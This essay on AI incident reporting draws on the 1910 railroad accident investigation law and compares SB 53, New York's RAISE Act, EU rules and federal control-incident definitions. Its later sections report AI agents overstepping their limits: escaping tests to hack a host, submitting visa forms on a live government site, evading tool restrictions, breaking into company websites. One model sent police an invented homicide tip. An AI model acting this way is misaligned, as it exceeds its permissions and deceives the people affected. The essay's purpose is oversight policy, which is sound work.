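# Mandatory investigation of AI incidents and the precedent of federal railroad accident inquiries

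## What the 1910 railroad accident law allowed, and why it bears on AI

Mandatory investigation of AI incidents would let a public body find out why an AI system caused harm or acted outside its limits, and would require the company concerned to supply the facts. Congress set a rule of this kind for American railroads in the Accident Reports Act, which became law on May 6, 1910. The act required railroads to report their accidents every month and allowed a federal agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission (the Commission), to investigate serious accidents, question witnesses under oath and publish causes and recommendations. Congress did not allow the Commission to order the changes it recommended.

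Congress had founded the Commission in 1887, and the Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety* lists it as the first federal agency to regulate commerce. It mainly regulated railroad rates. It took on safety work gradually, first by collecting a little data in the late 1880s and then by enforcing a series of narrow laws that Congress passed.

### The casualties

In *Prevention of Railroad Accidents* (1913), Commissioner C. C. McChord counted 188,037 deaths and 1,395,618 injuries on American railroads in the 24 years that the Commission's statistics covered. The yearly figures below come from the Commission's accident bulletins. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research arm of Congress, reprinted them in its *Historical Industry and Safety Overview* (1978).

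| Year | Employees killed | Employees injured | Passengers killed | Passengers injured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1907 | 4,218 | 64,930 | 571 | 14,324 |
| 1908 | 2,514 | 49,537 | 337 | 11,643 |
| 1909 | 2,843 | 57,926 | 333 | 13,593 |
| 1910 | 3,778 | not comparable | 441 | 12,766 |
| 1911 | 3,322 | not comparable | 317 | 15,278 |

In 1907 about one railroad employee in 400 died at work. The injury column has a gap because the reporting requirements changed in 1910, and the old and new counts do not match. Employee deaths fell by 40 percent between 1907 and 1908, two years before Congress passed the Act, while the workforce shrank by only 14 percent. Because deaths fell that far without federal investigators, a later fall is weak evidence that investigators caused it.

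Public attention centered on collisions and derailments. McChord counted 61,806 of them from 1907 to 1911, with 4,163 deaths, 63,002 injuries and about $50 million in property losses. That death toll equals a little over a fifth of the employee and passenger deaths in the table. The table leaves out trespassers, many of them walking along the tracks, who made up more than half of the people killed by railroads from 1890 to 1909. Investigating train wrecks would have prevented few of those deaths.

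### The 1901 law, and why it fell short

Congress first tried to learn the causes of railroad accidents by requiring the railroads to report them. A law passed on March 3, 1901 (U.S. Congress, 1901) required an officer of every interstate railroad to send the Commission a monthly report, under oath, of all collisions, derailments, and accidents to passengers or on-duty employees, with the nature, causes and circumstances of each. Failure to report within thirty days of the end of the month was a misdemeanor, with a fine of up to $100 for each offense and for each day of delay. Nobody suing for damages could use a report against the railroad that filed it. The Commission could prescribe the form of the reports, but it could not send anyone to inspect a wreck.

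The Commission summarized the reports in quarterly bulletins, which showed a pattern of errors in the train-order system that dispatchers used to tell crews where to meet and pass other trains. Dispatchers gave wrong orders, telegraph operators failed to deliver orders, and crews misread or forgot them.

The reports, though, were poor evidence of why a particular wreck had happened. McChord complained that railroad officials "often seemed to think it their duty to withhold essential facts" in case those facts hurt the company in court. By his account, some companies made it a policy to tell the Commission as little as possible. The Commission also could not devise a set of written questions that worked for a complicated collision, or for one where two or more people were to blame, so somebody had to cross-examine the witnesses.

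McChord was speaking for an agency that had gained power from this argument, so his complaint deserves slightly less weight. It is still striking because, if he was right, officials held back even though the 1901 law already kept the reports out of damages suits against the railroads that made them.

### The 1910 Act, clause by clause

The U.S. Congress (1910) replaced the 1901 law with a broader version that kept most of it, including the monthly sworn report and the fine of up to $100 a day. The new law extended the duty to report to accidents that damaged only equipment or roadbed, and to railroads in foreign as well as interstate commerce. In exchange, railroads no longer had to cover accidents in their annual reports to the Commission. Neither law covered near misses, such as two trains stopping just short of each other.

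Section 3 was the new part of the law. It let the Commission, or "any impartial investigator" it authorized, investigate any accident that caused serious injury to a person or serious damage to railroad property. The investigator could subpoena witnesses, administer oaths, take testimony and demand books, papers, orders, memoranda and other evidence. Railroads had to provide "all reasonable facilities", which Congress did not define.

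The 1910 Act's only fine was for late or missing reports. It set no penalty for a witness who ignored a subpoena, or for a railroad that refused an inspector access to a damaged engine. An investigator who met with a refusal would have had to look outside the Act for help.

Some states also had commissions that investigated accidents. When a state commission was investigating a wreck, Congress told the Commission to hold any inquiry of its own at the same time as the state's and together with it, "if convenient".

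The 1910 law required railroads to report accidents and produce evidence. It authorized the Commission to investigate but did not require it to. A Maryland law was worded a little more firmly. It said the state's commission "shall investigate" railroad accidents that caused death or injury, but only those the commission judged to need investigation, so it too could choose its cases.

Publication was also discretionary. The Commission was to report "when it deems it to the public interest", giving the cause of the accident and whatever recommendations it thought proper, and it chose how to make the report public. The National Archives' *Railroad Accident Reports*, a guide to the surviving files from 1911 to 1963, therefore overstates the law when it describes the investigation reports as required by the Act. Section 4 barred the use of the Commission's reports, and of the railroads' own monthly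 reports, in any suit for damages over the accident. This rule was wider than the 1901 version, which had protected only the railroad that filed the report.

The remaining sections let the Commission prescribe the form of the monthly reports, defined interstate and foreign commerce, and set the Act to take effect after sixty days. None of the eight sections required a railroad to adopt a recommendation, or even to respond to one.

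### What "without enforcement power" means

Investigative power is the authority to obtain facts, for example through subpoenas, sworn testimony and access to records. Remedial power is the authority to order a company to change its equipment or practices, with penalties if it refuses. The 1910 Act gave the Commission a good deal of investigative power but no remedial power. People who say the Act lacked enforcement power are referring to this lack of remedial power, which is a narrower gap than the phrase suggests, because the Commission could have a railroad prosecuted for failing to report a collision. But it could not make the railroad do anything to prevent another one unless some other law covered the cause.

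Other laws covered some causes of accidents. The table compares the Accident Reports Act with them, based on accounts from McChord, the Federal Railroad Administration and the *Historical Industry and Safety Overview*.

| Law | What railroads had to do | What the Commission could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety Appliance Acts, 1893, 1903 and 1910 | Fit automatic couplers, power brakes, grab irons, ladders and steps | Inspect cars; raise the required share of cars with power brakes; fix the number, size and position of some appliances |
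| Block signal resolution, 1906 | Nothing | Study block signals and report to Congress |
| Hours of Service Act, 1907 | Keep train crews to 16 hours on duty, and dispatchers to between 9 and 13 | Inspect and enforce the limits |
| Accident Reports Act, 1910 | Report monthly under oath; supply testimony, records and facilities | Investigate, publish and recommend |
| Locomotive boiler law, 1911 | Use only boilers in safe condition | Approve inspection rules and enforce them |

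The two kinds of power differed in the conduct that could be fined, not in the size of the fines. Most of the early safety laws carried penalties of $100 to $200 per violation, about what a railroad risked for a single late accident report.

On January 22, 1912, at Kinmundy, Illinois, a train on the Illinois Central ran into the back of a standing train at 30 miles an hour or more, where the speed limit was 10. The Commission could put the crew under oath, establish the speed, publish the finding and advise the railroad to enforce its limits, but none of the laws in the table gave it authority over train speeds. Nor did they cover rail quality, track condition, the use of wooden passenger cars or the wording of operating rules, all of which McChord said the Commission kept finding at fault in its early investigations.

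Train orders were the biggest example. Of 47 collisions that the Commission's inspectors had investigated by the time of McChord's address, 23 came from failures in that system. McChord thought the only certain remedy was some form of block system, which keeps trains apart by normally admitting one at a time to each section of track. The Commission had no power to require it and had been saying so for years. It sent Congress a draft bill with its annual report for 1903. By December 1904 a letter to the editor, which the Railroad Gazette printed as *Compulsory Block Signaling* (1904), noted that the Commission had asked repeatedly and that the President had recommended such a law as well. A member of Congress introduced a bill in the winter of 1905, and others brought it back at every later session. It had still not passed when McChord spoke. A railroad that read a federal report blaming train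 orders for a fatal collision could lawfully go on using train orders. (In 1920 Congress did let the Commission require automatic train control, equipment that slows or stops a train when its driver does not respond to a signal.)

Congress ordered railroads to replace their couplers but left collisions to inquiry and advice, probably in large part because the coupler problem already had a known solution. Brakemen lost hands and lives stepping between cars to work the old link-and-pin couplers. The cause was obvious, and a coupler that locked on impact was available. The *Historical Industry and Safety Overview* finds that Congress did the same in many of the early laws, picking a well-defined hazard, finding an existing device and making every railroad use it.

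Even so, the coupler law took years to take full effect. Congress passed it in 1893 with a deadline of January 1898 for brakes and couplers, but railroads won two extensions, to August 1900. The law also originally required a "sufficient" number of cars in each train to have power brakes. This was too vague to enforce, so in 1903 Congress set a minimum of 50 percent and let the Commission raise it, which it did, to 75 and then 85 percent. An order backed by penalties has to specify exactly what the company must do, and in 1910 there was less agreement on what railroads should do to prevent collisions.

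According to McChord, the Commission assigned accident investigations to the same inspectors who enforced the safety-appliance and hours-of-service laws, under the chief of a new Division of Safety Appliances. The National Archives' *Records of the Federal Railroad Administration* dates that division to July 1, 1911; before then, the secretary's office had handled the coupler law. The division took over related accident and hours work and became the Division of Safety in 1914, then the Bureau of Safety in 1917.

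Investigations began in June 1911, more than a year after the Act passed, and the inspectors had completed only 85 by the time of McChord's address. The railroads were then averaging more than 12,000 collisions and derailments a year. A trainmaster giving evidence about a wreck might also have been mindful that the inspector questioning him could report the railroad for a defective coupler. So the Commission was not purely a fact-finder, even though the 1910 Act, read alone, describes it as one.

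### Who wanted the Act

The Commission was the clearest advocate of independent federal investigation. McChord describes six years of agitation before Congress acted, and presents such investigation as the agency's answer to the failure of the 1901 reports. The Commission had experience with this kind of campaign. Edward Moseley, its secretary from 1887 to 1911, began pressing for automatic couplers in 1889. *The Life Work of Edward A. Moseley in the Service of Humanity* (Morgan 1913) describes him as the champion of railroad safety laws for a quarter of a century, though Morgan was a friend and wrote the book as a tribute.

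Railroad unions probably supported the 1910 law, since they had pressed Congress on safety for years. In April 1900 H. R. Fuller, the legislative representative of five unions of engineers, firemen, conductors, trainmen and telegraphers, testified before a Senate subcommittee on a bill to amend the coupler law. According to the catalogue summary of that hearing, *Testimony of H. R. Fuller* (1900), the bill would have revised reporting requirements to show the causes of accidents.

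Congress changed the 1910 bill, H.R. 3649, before passing it. A subcommittee of the Senate's Committee on Interstate Commerce took evidence at a hearing on February 5, recorded in *Railroad accidents* (1910). Senator Shelby Cullom then proposed changes in a *Report amending H. 3649*. The House and Senate settled their differences in a conference committee, which issued the report *Reports and investigations of railway accidents* (1910).

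There is better evidence of how the railroads viewed safety laws in general than of how they viewed the accident bill. *The Roll Call*, a campaigning magazine column, complained in March 1910 that railroads had repeatedly opposed such laws, calling them "paternalistic", "socialistic" and an unwarranted interference with the owners' property. But the column was arguing for a law on the size of train crews, and its examples were laws on couplers, working hours and employers' liability, which differed in kind from the accident bill. Judging only by incentives, a railroad might well have minded an inquiry less than an order to refit its cars, since an inquiry cost little and section 4 kept its results away from injured plaintiffs. Still, the companies that McChord accused of telling the Commission as little as possible are unlikely to have welcomed the subpoenas.

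### The same choice for AI

Lawmakers who want to learn from AI incidents face the same choice. They can give an investigator power only to obtain logs, internal messages and testimony from a company that trains or runs AI systems, or they can also let the investigator order a remedy, such as withdrawing a model or restricting what it may do. This choice arises for both AI incident reporting laws and proposed AI investigation boards.

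The coupler law is a reason to investigate before regulating. Congress could write an enforceable rule because it knew what caused the injuries and a device to prevent them was available. When an AI system does something its own developer cannot fully explain, a legislature may have nothing so definite to require, and an order written too early could name the wrong remedy or be as hard to enforce as the requirement for "sufficient" brakes. Investigation alone may not be enough, however. The Commission had several years of published accident records to support the use of block signals, but railroads remained free to decline them. The railroad case is useful because one agency had authority both to investigate accidents and to enforce safety requirements, over the same companies in the same years, which gives some chance of separating the effects of the two powers.

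The railroad precedent only partly fits AI. Train wrecks happen in the open and leave casualties and debris, so a railroad could misrepresent the cause of a collision but could hardly hide the collision itself. An AI incident may leave no trace outside the company's own records. The Commission also regulated railroad rates, so a railroad that ignored its safety advice would still have to deal with it over freight charges, which may have given its advice more weight. An AI safety board that investigated and made recommendations but did not regulate the industry would lack that leverage.

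## Deciding which events must be reported, and how soon

An investigator can only choose among the events it learns about. Under the 1901 and 1910 laws, the railroads reported accidents to the Commission in a monthly list that a company officer swore to. This worked fairly well for fatal wrecks, because newspapers covered them and an omission would have been easy to catch. It worked less well for an injury like a switchman's crushed hand, which perhaps only the crew, the foreman and the company doctor knew about.

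### What counted as a railroad accident

The reporting laws, read literally, covered every collision and derailment, including two empty cars bumping together in a yard. The Commission kept the lists manageable by using its power over the form of the reports to set minimums. An employee's injury had to be reported only if it kept him from his ordinary work for more than a set time, for years three days, in the ten days after the accident. A collision or derailment that hurt nobody had to be reported only if the damage to railroad property exceeded a certain dollar amount.

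Minimums like these give a company a reason to keep incidents just below the reporting threshold. A railroad has to report a brakeman's badly sprained ankle if he stays home for four days, but not if his foreman persuades him to return on the fourth morning and calls whatever he does there his ordinary work. Damage thresholds left similar room because the railroad's own staff priced the repairs. Honest estimates for a derailed boxcar can differ by a fair amount, so staff could choose the lower one without lying.

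A damage threshold can distort the accident count even when everyone reports honestly. From the late 1950s until 1975 the minimum stood at $750, while consumer prices rose by about three quarters. A derailment that fell below the minimum at the start of that period could exceed it by the end, so the count rose partly because repairs cost more. Regulators then raised the minimum to $1,750, which immediately dropped some accidents from the count. The minimum also affected how accidents were classified. A collision that injured someone but did little damage was recorded as a "train-service accident" instead of a "train accident", so a low repair estimate could keep a collision out of the train-accident figures even though the injury was still reported.

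It is hard to know how much the railroads hid around 1910. McChord mainly complained that officials withheld the causes of accidents, not that they left accidents unreported. Comparing injuries with deaths provides a rough check, since deaths are much harder to hide. If railroads had been hiding more and more minor injuries, reported injuries per death should have fallen. For employees, the ratio rose from about 15 in 1907 to about 20 in 1908 and 1909. This is evidence against growing concealment just before the Act, but the ratio would not reveal steady concealment, and a change in the mix of accidents could also have affected it.

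Better evidence comes from much later. In 1989 Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, examined several railroads' records and found that the railroads had underreported injuries and accidents. In 1996 the Federal Railroad Administration told railroads to adopt policies against harassing or intimidating injured workers to keep them from reporting, which suggests that some supervisors had been doing it.

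The 1910 break in the employee-injury figures came at almost the same time that federal investigation became possible, so nobody can confidently compare injuries before and after. A legislature that later tightens an AI reporting law could avoid this problem by having companies count incidents under both the old and new definitions for a year or two.

### The AI reporting laws

AI companies also report on themselves, but the laws passed so far set a much higher threshold for reporting than the railroads faced. The table shows the main duties as of December 2026. SB 53 is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and the RAISE Act is its New York counterpart. Companies may sign the EU AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the Act.

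| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty | Start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | California Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | January 1, 2026 |
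| RAISE Act, as amended | Close to California's | 72 hours from learning of the incident | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duty August 2, 2025; fines August 2, 2026 |
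| EU code of practice | As in the Act, with serious cybersecurity breaches listed separately | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm, from awareness of the model's involvement | EU AI Office | None of its own | Published July 2025 |

New York narrowed its RAISE Act before it took effect. Under the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025, reportable incidents would have included a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of a developer's controls, if the event was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of mass harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought the law close to California's and set it to take effect in January 2027. In Europe, lawmakers agreed during 2026 to postpone most rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built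 into regulated products. They left the duty for general-purpose models in place.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, counts Illinois as a third state that has enacted incident reporting for the most capable models. California is still working out how to apply its law, SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, a November report from the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) treats the state's choices about implementation as open and likely to influence other governments.

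California's definition matters most for American companies, since New York has largely copied it. Three of its four triggers require harm to have already occurred. The fourth does not, but it applies only if the model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

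The first big test of this definition went badly. OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and SB 53 did not cover it, as Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing this one. Scott Wiener, the legislator who wrote both, called the result a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. So the company whose incident fell below the line was among those asking for a lower one, which is not what the simple story about thresholds predicts. (A company that has already had its bad publicity may also prefer that its competitors have to report too.)

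The 1910 Act required railroads to report a wide range of accidents, many of them minor, and allowed the Commission to investigate the serious ones. California's threshold for reporting AI incidents is about as high as the Act's threshold for investigation, or higher. The state does not require a report to the Office of Emergency Services for the AI equivalent of a derailment that hurt nobody. An investigator that depended on those reports would see only the worst events and could not tell whether they were isolated or the most severe results of a common failure.

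One can reasonably argue for a high reporting threshold, because a company running millions of automated tests will constantly see odd behavior, and reports of it all could overwhelm a small state office. The Commission's inspectors could likewise investigate only a tiny share of the wrecks, but the Commission could count a derailment without investigating it. A short monthly count of lesser AI incidents, with full reports only for serious ones, would take much less work than full reports on everything and would still let the office see patterns across incidents.

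The fines are also small for the companies concerned. California's penalty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine for one violation cannot exceed 0.2 percent of a developer's annual revenue. A railroad's fine of up to $100 a day was tiny too, but it grew each day the report was late.

### The federal definitions and the White House demand

Federal officials took a different approach in October 2026, with a much broader definition and no clear penalty. On October 16 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. These are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, often with little supervision. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*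 (2026) uses the administration's term "super intelligence" for such AI and defines two kinds of event:

- A control incident is an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these to define the scope of the task or to ensure human oversight.
- A near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

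Under both definitions, an event qualifies if the agent crossed a boundary, even if it caused no harm and affected no one outside the company. This is a sensible adaptation of the railroad model, which identified events by wreckage or injury, because an agent's escape from its test environment reveals a flaw in containment even if the agent then does nothing bad.

An action is "uninstructed" here only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. An attacker can direct an agent by, for example, hiding commands in a web page that the agent reads. An agent hijacked this way has not caused a control incident, though it may well have caused a cybersecurity incident. The distinction helps in finding causes, but it also lets companies change an event's category. A company that blames an outside attacker for its agent's behavior removes the event from the control-incident count, much as a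 railroad with a low repair estimate removed a collision from the train-accident count.

"Significant" is even more open to interpretation. The guidance calls for each company to set its own indicators, criteria and severity scores, and it lists severity scoring among the areas for future work. Until there is a common scale, each company will in effect set its own reporting threshold.

A week before the guidance appeared, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, the AI task force that President Trump had announced on October 4, had demanded much more. Responding to Anthropic's disclosure that its models had misused government websites, it said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm. The statement, printed in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), called the process "not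 optional" and a national security obligation. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described this as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

The legal force of the demand is doubtful. The statement cited no statute, defined neither "incident" nor "immediately", and set no penalty. It pointed instead to a memorandum of understanding with the leading companies, which Trump has called "morally binding", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Officials generally need a law from Congress, or a regulation made under one, before they can fine a company for failing to report an incident. At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force discussed no new laws or rules. It assigned Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary, to build a system through which companies would report. Its 120-day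 working period runs to February 12, 2027.

Companies may comply anyway. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission is one of the task force's leaders, and few AI developers would want a dispute with the national security agencies over a notification. But this pressure is political and could weaken when the officials applying it leave, whereas in 1910 a railroad that failed to file its monthly report was committing a misdemeanor.

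### Twenty visa applications

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one of the cases behind the White House demand. An Anthropic model under test was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there. It submitted 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and an official told Curi and colleagues that nobody had hacked or compromised its systems.

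Hoefer thinks this looks a lot like a control incident, and that seems right. The operator had confined the task to a practice environment, and the model left it without being told to. The word "significant" is the weak point, because a company that wanted to keep the event out of its count could argue that 20 unusable forms did no damage. But the model repeated the action on a government system, and the operator did not notice for weeks. Those facts are better evidence of the state of the controls than what happened to the applications.

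The event falls well short of the reporting threshold in California's law. Nobody died or was injured, and the model did not deceive Anthropic to escape its monitoring. New York's law was not yet in force, and it probably would not have required a report either. The EU duty applies only to serious harm of a kind that did not occur here. Only the White House demand clearly covers the case, and the task force issued it after Anthropic had come forward.

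### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

The second case is harder to classify. On July 18, 2026, at 11:27 p.m., Claude Haiku 4.5 sent an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had assigned the model to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description. The page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's report. The police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

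Anthropic had forbidden the model to make destructive submissions, buy things, sign in to sites, open accounts or type in personal information, but it had not told the model to leave forms alone. So the model arguably broke no explicit rule, and "perform example tasks" on a page with a form could even be read as an instruction to submit it. Whether this was a control incident depends on how the word "implicit" is interpreted. Most people would say that a ban on destructive submissions implies a ban on giving police false evidence about a murder, which would make this a control incident. A company's lawyer could defensibly disagree.

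If the lawyer won, the tip might still qualify as a near miss, because a model that sends invented statements through live forms could foreseeably cross a clearer boundary next time. The spam filter prevented harm to the homicide investigation, but that does not help with this classification, because the federal definitions concern the operator's control over the agent and the filter belonged to someone else.

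No law in the table would have required a report here either, because the model deceived the police rather than its developer, and the tip hurt nobody. California's law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so the law might not have applied to it however bad the outcome.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the tip anyway. It also disclosed that models ran commands on an outside server through a software flaw, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or access token, and used link shorteners to evade limits on a web tool. The company judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them, but the public has only the company's selection of cases and its view of their severity. Other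 companies may choose differently. Google's Gemini model guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a test in May, and Google did not disclose this until the *Wall Street Journal* approached it, according to Bot Mutiny.

### Near misses

Because the 1910 Act left out near misses, a dispatcher's bad order entered the federal record only if the trains collided. This lost a lot of information, since the same error could end harmlessly if an engineer happened to look up in time.

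Hoefer makes this argument for AI. Unlike a single accident, a collection of near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing and which safeguards keep preventing the failure. The federal guidance gives companies channels for sharing near misses with the three agencies. GovAI, a research group on AI governance, has recommended that reporting laws cover near misses too, which none of the laws in the table clearly does at present.

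A legal duty may be the wrong way to get near misses reported, though. Outsiders can often discover an accident that a company failed to report, but almost never a near miss, so a penalty for silence would be close to unenforceable. A strict duty might even lead staff to stop recording near misses. Transport regulators have mostly relied on protecting the people who report them. Since 1976, NASA, which does not enforce aviation rules, has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation. Pilots who promptly report an inadvertent violation can usually avoid a penalty. The Federal Railroad Administration began testing a similar system for railroad workers in 2007, almost a century after the Accident Reports Act. In both systems, the report comes from the person who saw the event, who often has less reason than the company to keep quiet.

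Near misses are easier to find with AI than they were on the railroads, because an AI agent's actions usually leave a transcript, while a dispatcher's near miss existed mainly in the memory of the people involved. A company that keeps its transcripts can search them months later for near misses that nobody noticed at the time.

### When the clock starts

The Philadelphia police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. That phrase combines two delays with different causes. According to TechCrunch's account, as summarized by Bot Mutiny, Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic notified the police nine days later, on October 7, according to both that account and CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Anthropic's own report gives October 8, the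 day the company met with the police, which may explain the difference. On either date, nearly nine tenths of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew there was something to report.

All the deadlines in the AI table run from discovery or awareness, or leave the timing vague. If the tip had been reportable everywhere, Anthropic would have met California's 15-day deadline of October 13 but missed New York's 72-hour deadline by about six days. Neither deadline would have applied to the first 72 days.

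Railroads had thirty days to report an accident, counted from the end of the month in which it happened, whether or not the head office knew about it. The table applies that rule to the Anthropic cases and adds an older case. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accessed other organizations' systems in January 2026, during a cybersecurity test that staff had mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic did not discover this until August.

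| Event | Time to detection | Detection to notice or publication | Deadline under the railroad rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access to outside systems, January | 6 to 8 months | 1 to 6 weeks | March 2 |
| One visa application, May | 4 to 5 months | 1 to 2½ weeks | June 30 |
| False police tip, July 18 | 72 days | 9 or 10 days | August 30 |
| 19 visa applications, August | 3 weeks to 2 months | 1 to 2½ weeks | September 30 |

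Anthropic would have missed every one of these deadlines, and in three of the four cases the deadline would have passed before the company knew of the event. The railroad rule therefore looks harsh when applied directly to AI. A railroad learned of a collision within hours, so even with a deadline that ran from the accident, it only had to file the paperwork on time. An AI company under the same deadline would be punished for failing to detect an event, which may be fair if it had no real monitoring and unfair if the event was very hard to detect.

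Worse, a deadline that runs only from discovery rewards a company for not looking for incidents. Anthropic found the January event by scanning roughly 481 million transcripts. A company that skipped the scan would have missed the event and broken no reporting deadline. The companies that search hardest will also report the most incidents and so look the most dangerous.

The word "discovery" can also be read in different ways. Anthropic reported that it told the Philadelphia police "as soon as our technical review was complete". If discovery occurs when a reviewer first flags a transcript, the company took nine or ten days to notify them. If it occurs when the company finishes deciding what happened, the company took almost no time, and a slower review would have postponed the deadline. New York's original bill addressed this by also starting the 72 hours when a developer had enough facts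 to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred.

Lawmakers could go further by counting the reporting deadline from when a company with reasonable monitoring would have found the event. They would then have to define reasonable monitoring. They could start from existing guidance by NIST, NSA and CISA, which is voluntary and asks companies to monitor agents for unexpected activity and check that the monitors work. A simpler measure would be to require every report to give three dates: when the event happened, when anyone first flagged it, and when the company first told somebody outside. A regulator could then see which companies take months to notice an event.

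## Gathering evidence and finding the cause

To find the cause of an accident, the Commission needed more than a date and a casualty count, so it sent inspectors to the wreck to question the crews and measure what remained of the trains. The inspectors had to work quickly because railroads wanted blocked main lines cleared by nightfall. The Commission had only enough inspectors to investigate a small share of the accidents that railroads reported.

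### How an inquiry ran

The monthly reports came too late to start an inquiry. A railroad had until October 30 to report a wreck that happened on September 2, and by then it would have repaired the track and scrapped the cars. So the Commission had to act on faster news. It helped to have inspectors already working nearby, checking couplers and crews' hours.

The investigation of a collision at Stamford, Connecticut, on June 12, 1913, is a good example of the routine because Commissioner McChord's report, *In re Investigation of Accident* (1913), sets out the evidence witness by witness. One express had stopped to change from a steam to an electric locomotive when another ran into the back of it, killing 6 passengers and injuring 22 people. Inspectors in the area reached Stamford soon afterwards, and the Commission sent others to help. It held a public hearing with Connecticut's commission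 on June 18 and 19, and approved the report on July 7, 25 days after the collision.

The New York, New Haven & Hartford Railroad appeared with two lawyers, its general manager and its general superintendent. The Commission had its chief inspector, H. W. Belnap, and an attorney. The report names no lawyer for C. J. Dougherty, the engineman (driver) of the second train, who had the most to fear from the outcome.

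Dougherty testified that his brakes had not worked well. Investigators can check a claim like this if somebody examines the cars soon enough. In an air brake, compressed air pushes a piston that presses the brake shoes against the wheels, and if the piston travels too far, the brake is weak. The railroad's air-brake inspector reached the wreck within 20 minutes and measured the piston travel. On four of the seven cars he could measure, it was over 8 inches, the point at which the railroad's staff were supposed to adjust it. He still thought the brakes had good holding power. He worked for the railroad, which would have preferred to blame the engineman rather than the brakes, but the Commission could weigh his opinion against his measurements.

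The written records also helped. The passing times that signal operators noted on the train sheet put Dougherty's average speed over the last 4.5 miles at 67.5 miles an hour. Two days before the collision, he had written "Brake no good" about the same locomotive in the repair book at Stamford. A machinist had signed the page without checking off that item and admitted at the hearing that he did not know much about air brakes.

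### How many accidents the Commission examined

The Commission investigated less than 1 percent of collisions and derailments. McChord reported 85 investigations over a period of one to two years, when the railroads averaged about 12,400 collisions and derailments a year, so inspectors examined between one in 145 and one in 290. The range depends on when he spoke, which was probably in 1912, since the latest accident bulletin he cited covered the first three months of that year, but the Senate did not print the address until July 1913.

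Of the 37 inspectors, 31 mainly enforced the safety-appliance laws and 6 the limits on working hours. Their chief had sent the Commission reports on 72 of the 85 accidents, and summaries of 53 had appeared in the quarterly bulletins. The Commission printed the most important reports separately. To investigate broken rails, it borrowed a specialist from the federal Bureau of Standards, which also ran laboratory tests.

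The small share matters less because most collisions and derailments killed nobody. There was about one death for every 15. Stamford and the two collisions described below killed 40 people, nearly 5 percent of the deaths that collisions and derailments caused in an average year. By choosing the deadliest wrecks, an investigator can learn about a fair share of the deaths from very few cases.

Choosing which accidents to investigate by their severity skews what investigators learn. Fast passenger trains will be over-represented, and a fault that mostly causes low-cost accidents in freight yards may never be investigated. An AI investigator with a small staff would face the same problem and could partly avoid it by also examining a few minor incidents chosen at random.

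### The collision at North Haven

Less than three months after Stamford, the same railroad had a much worse collision at North Haven, a few miles from New Haven. Shortly before 7 a.m. on September 2, 1913, in thick fog, the White Mountain Express ran past a danger signal and into the back of the Bar Harbor Express, which was standing about 100 feet beyond the signal. *Twenty-One Die in Awful Trainwreck*, a newspaper report from that day, put the White Mountain Express's speed at probably 40 miles an hour. Its locomotive went through two wooden sleeping cars at the rear of the standing train, and twenty-one people died.

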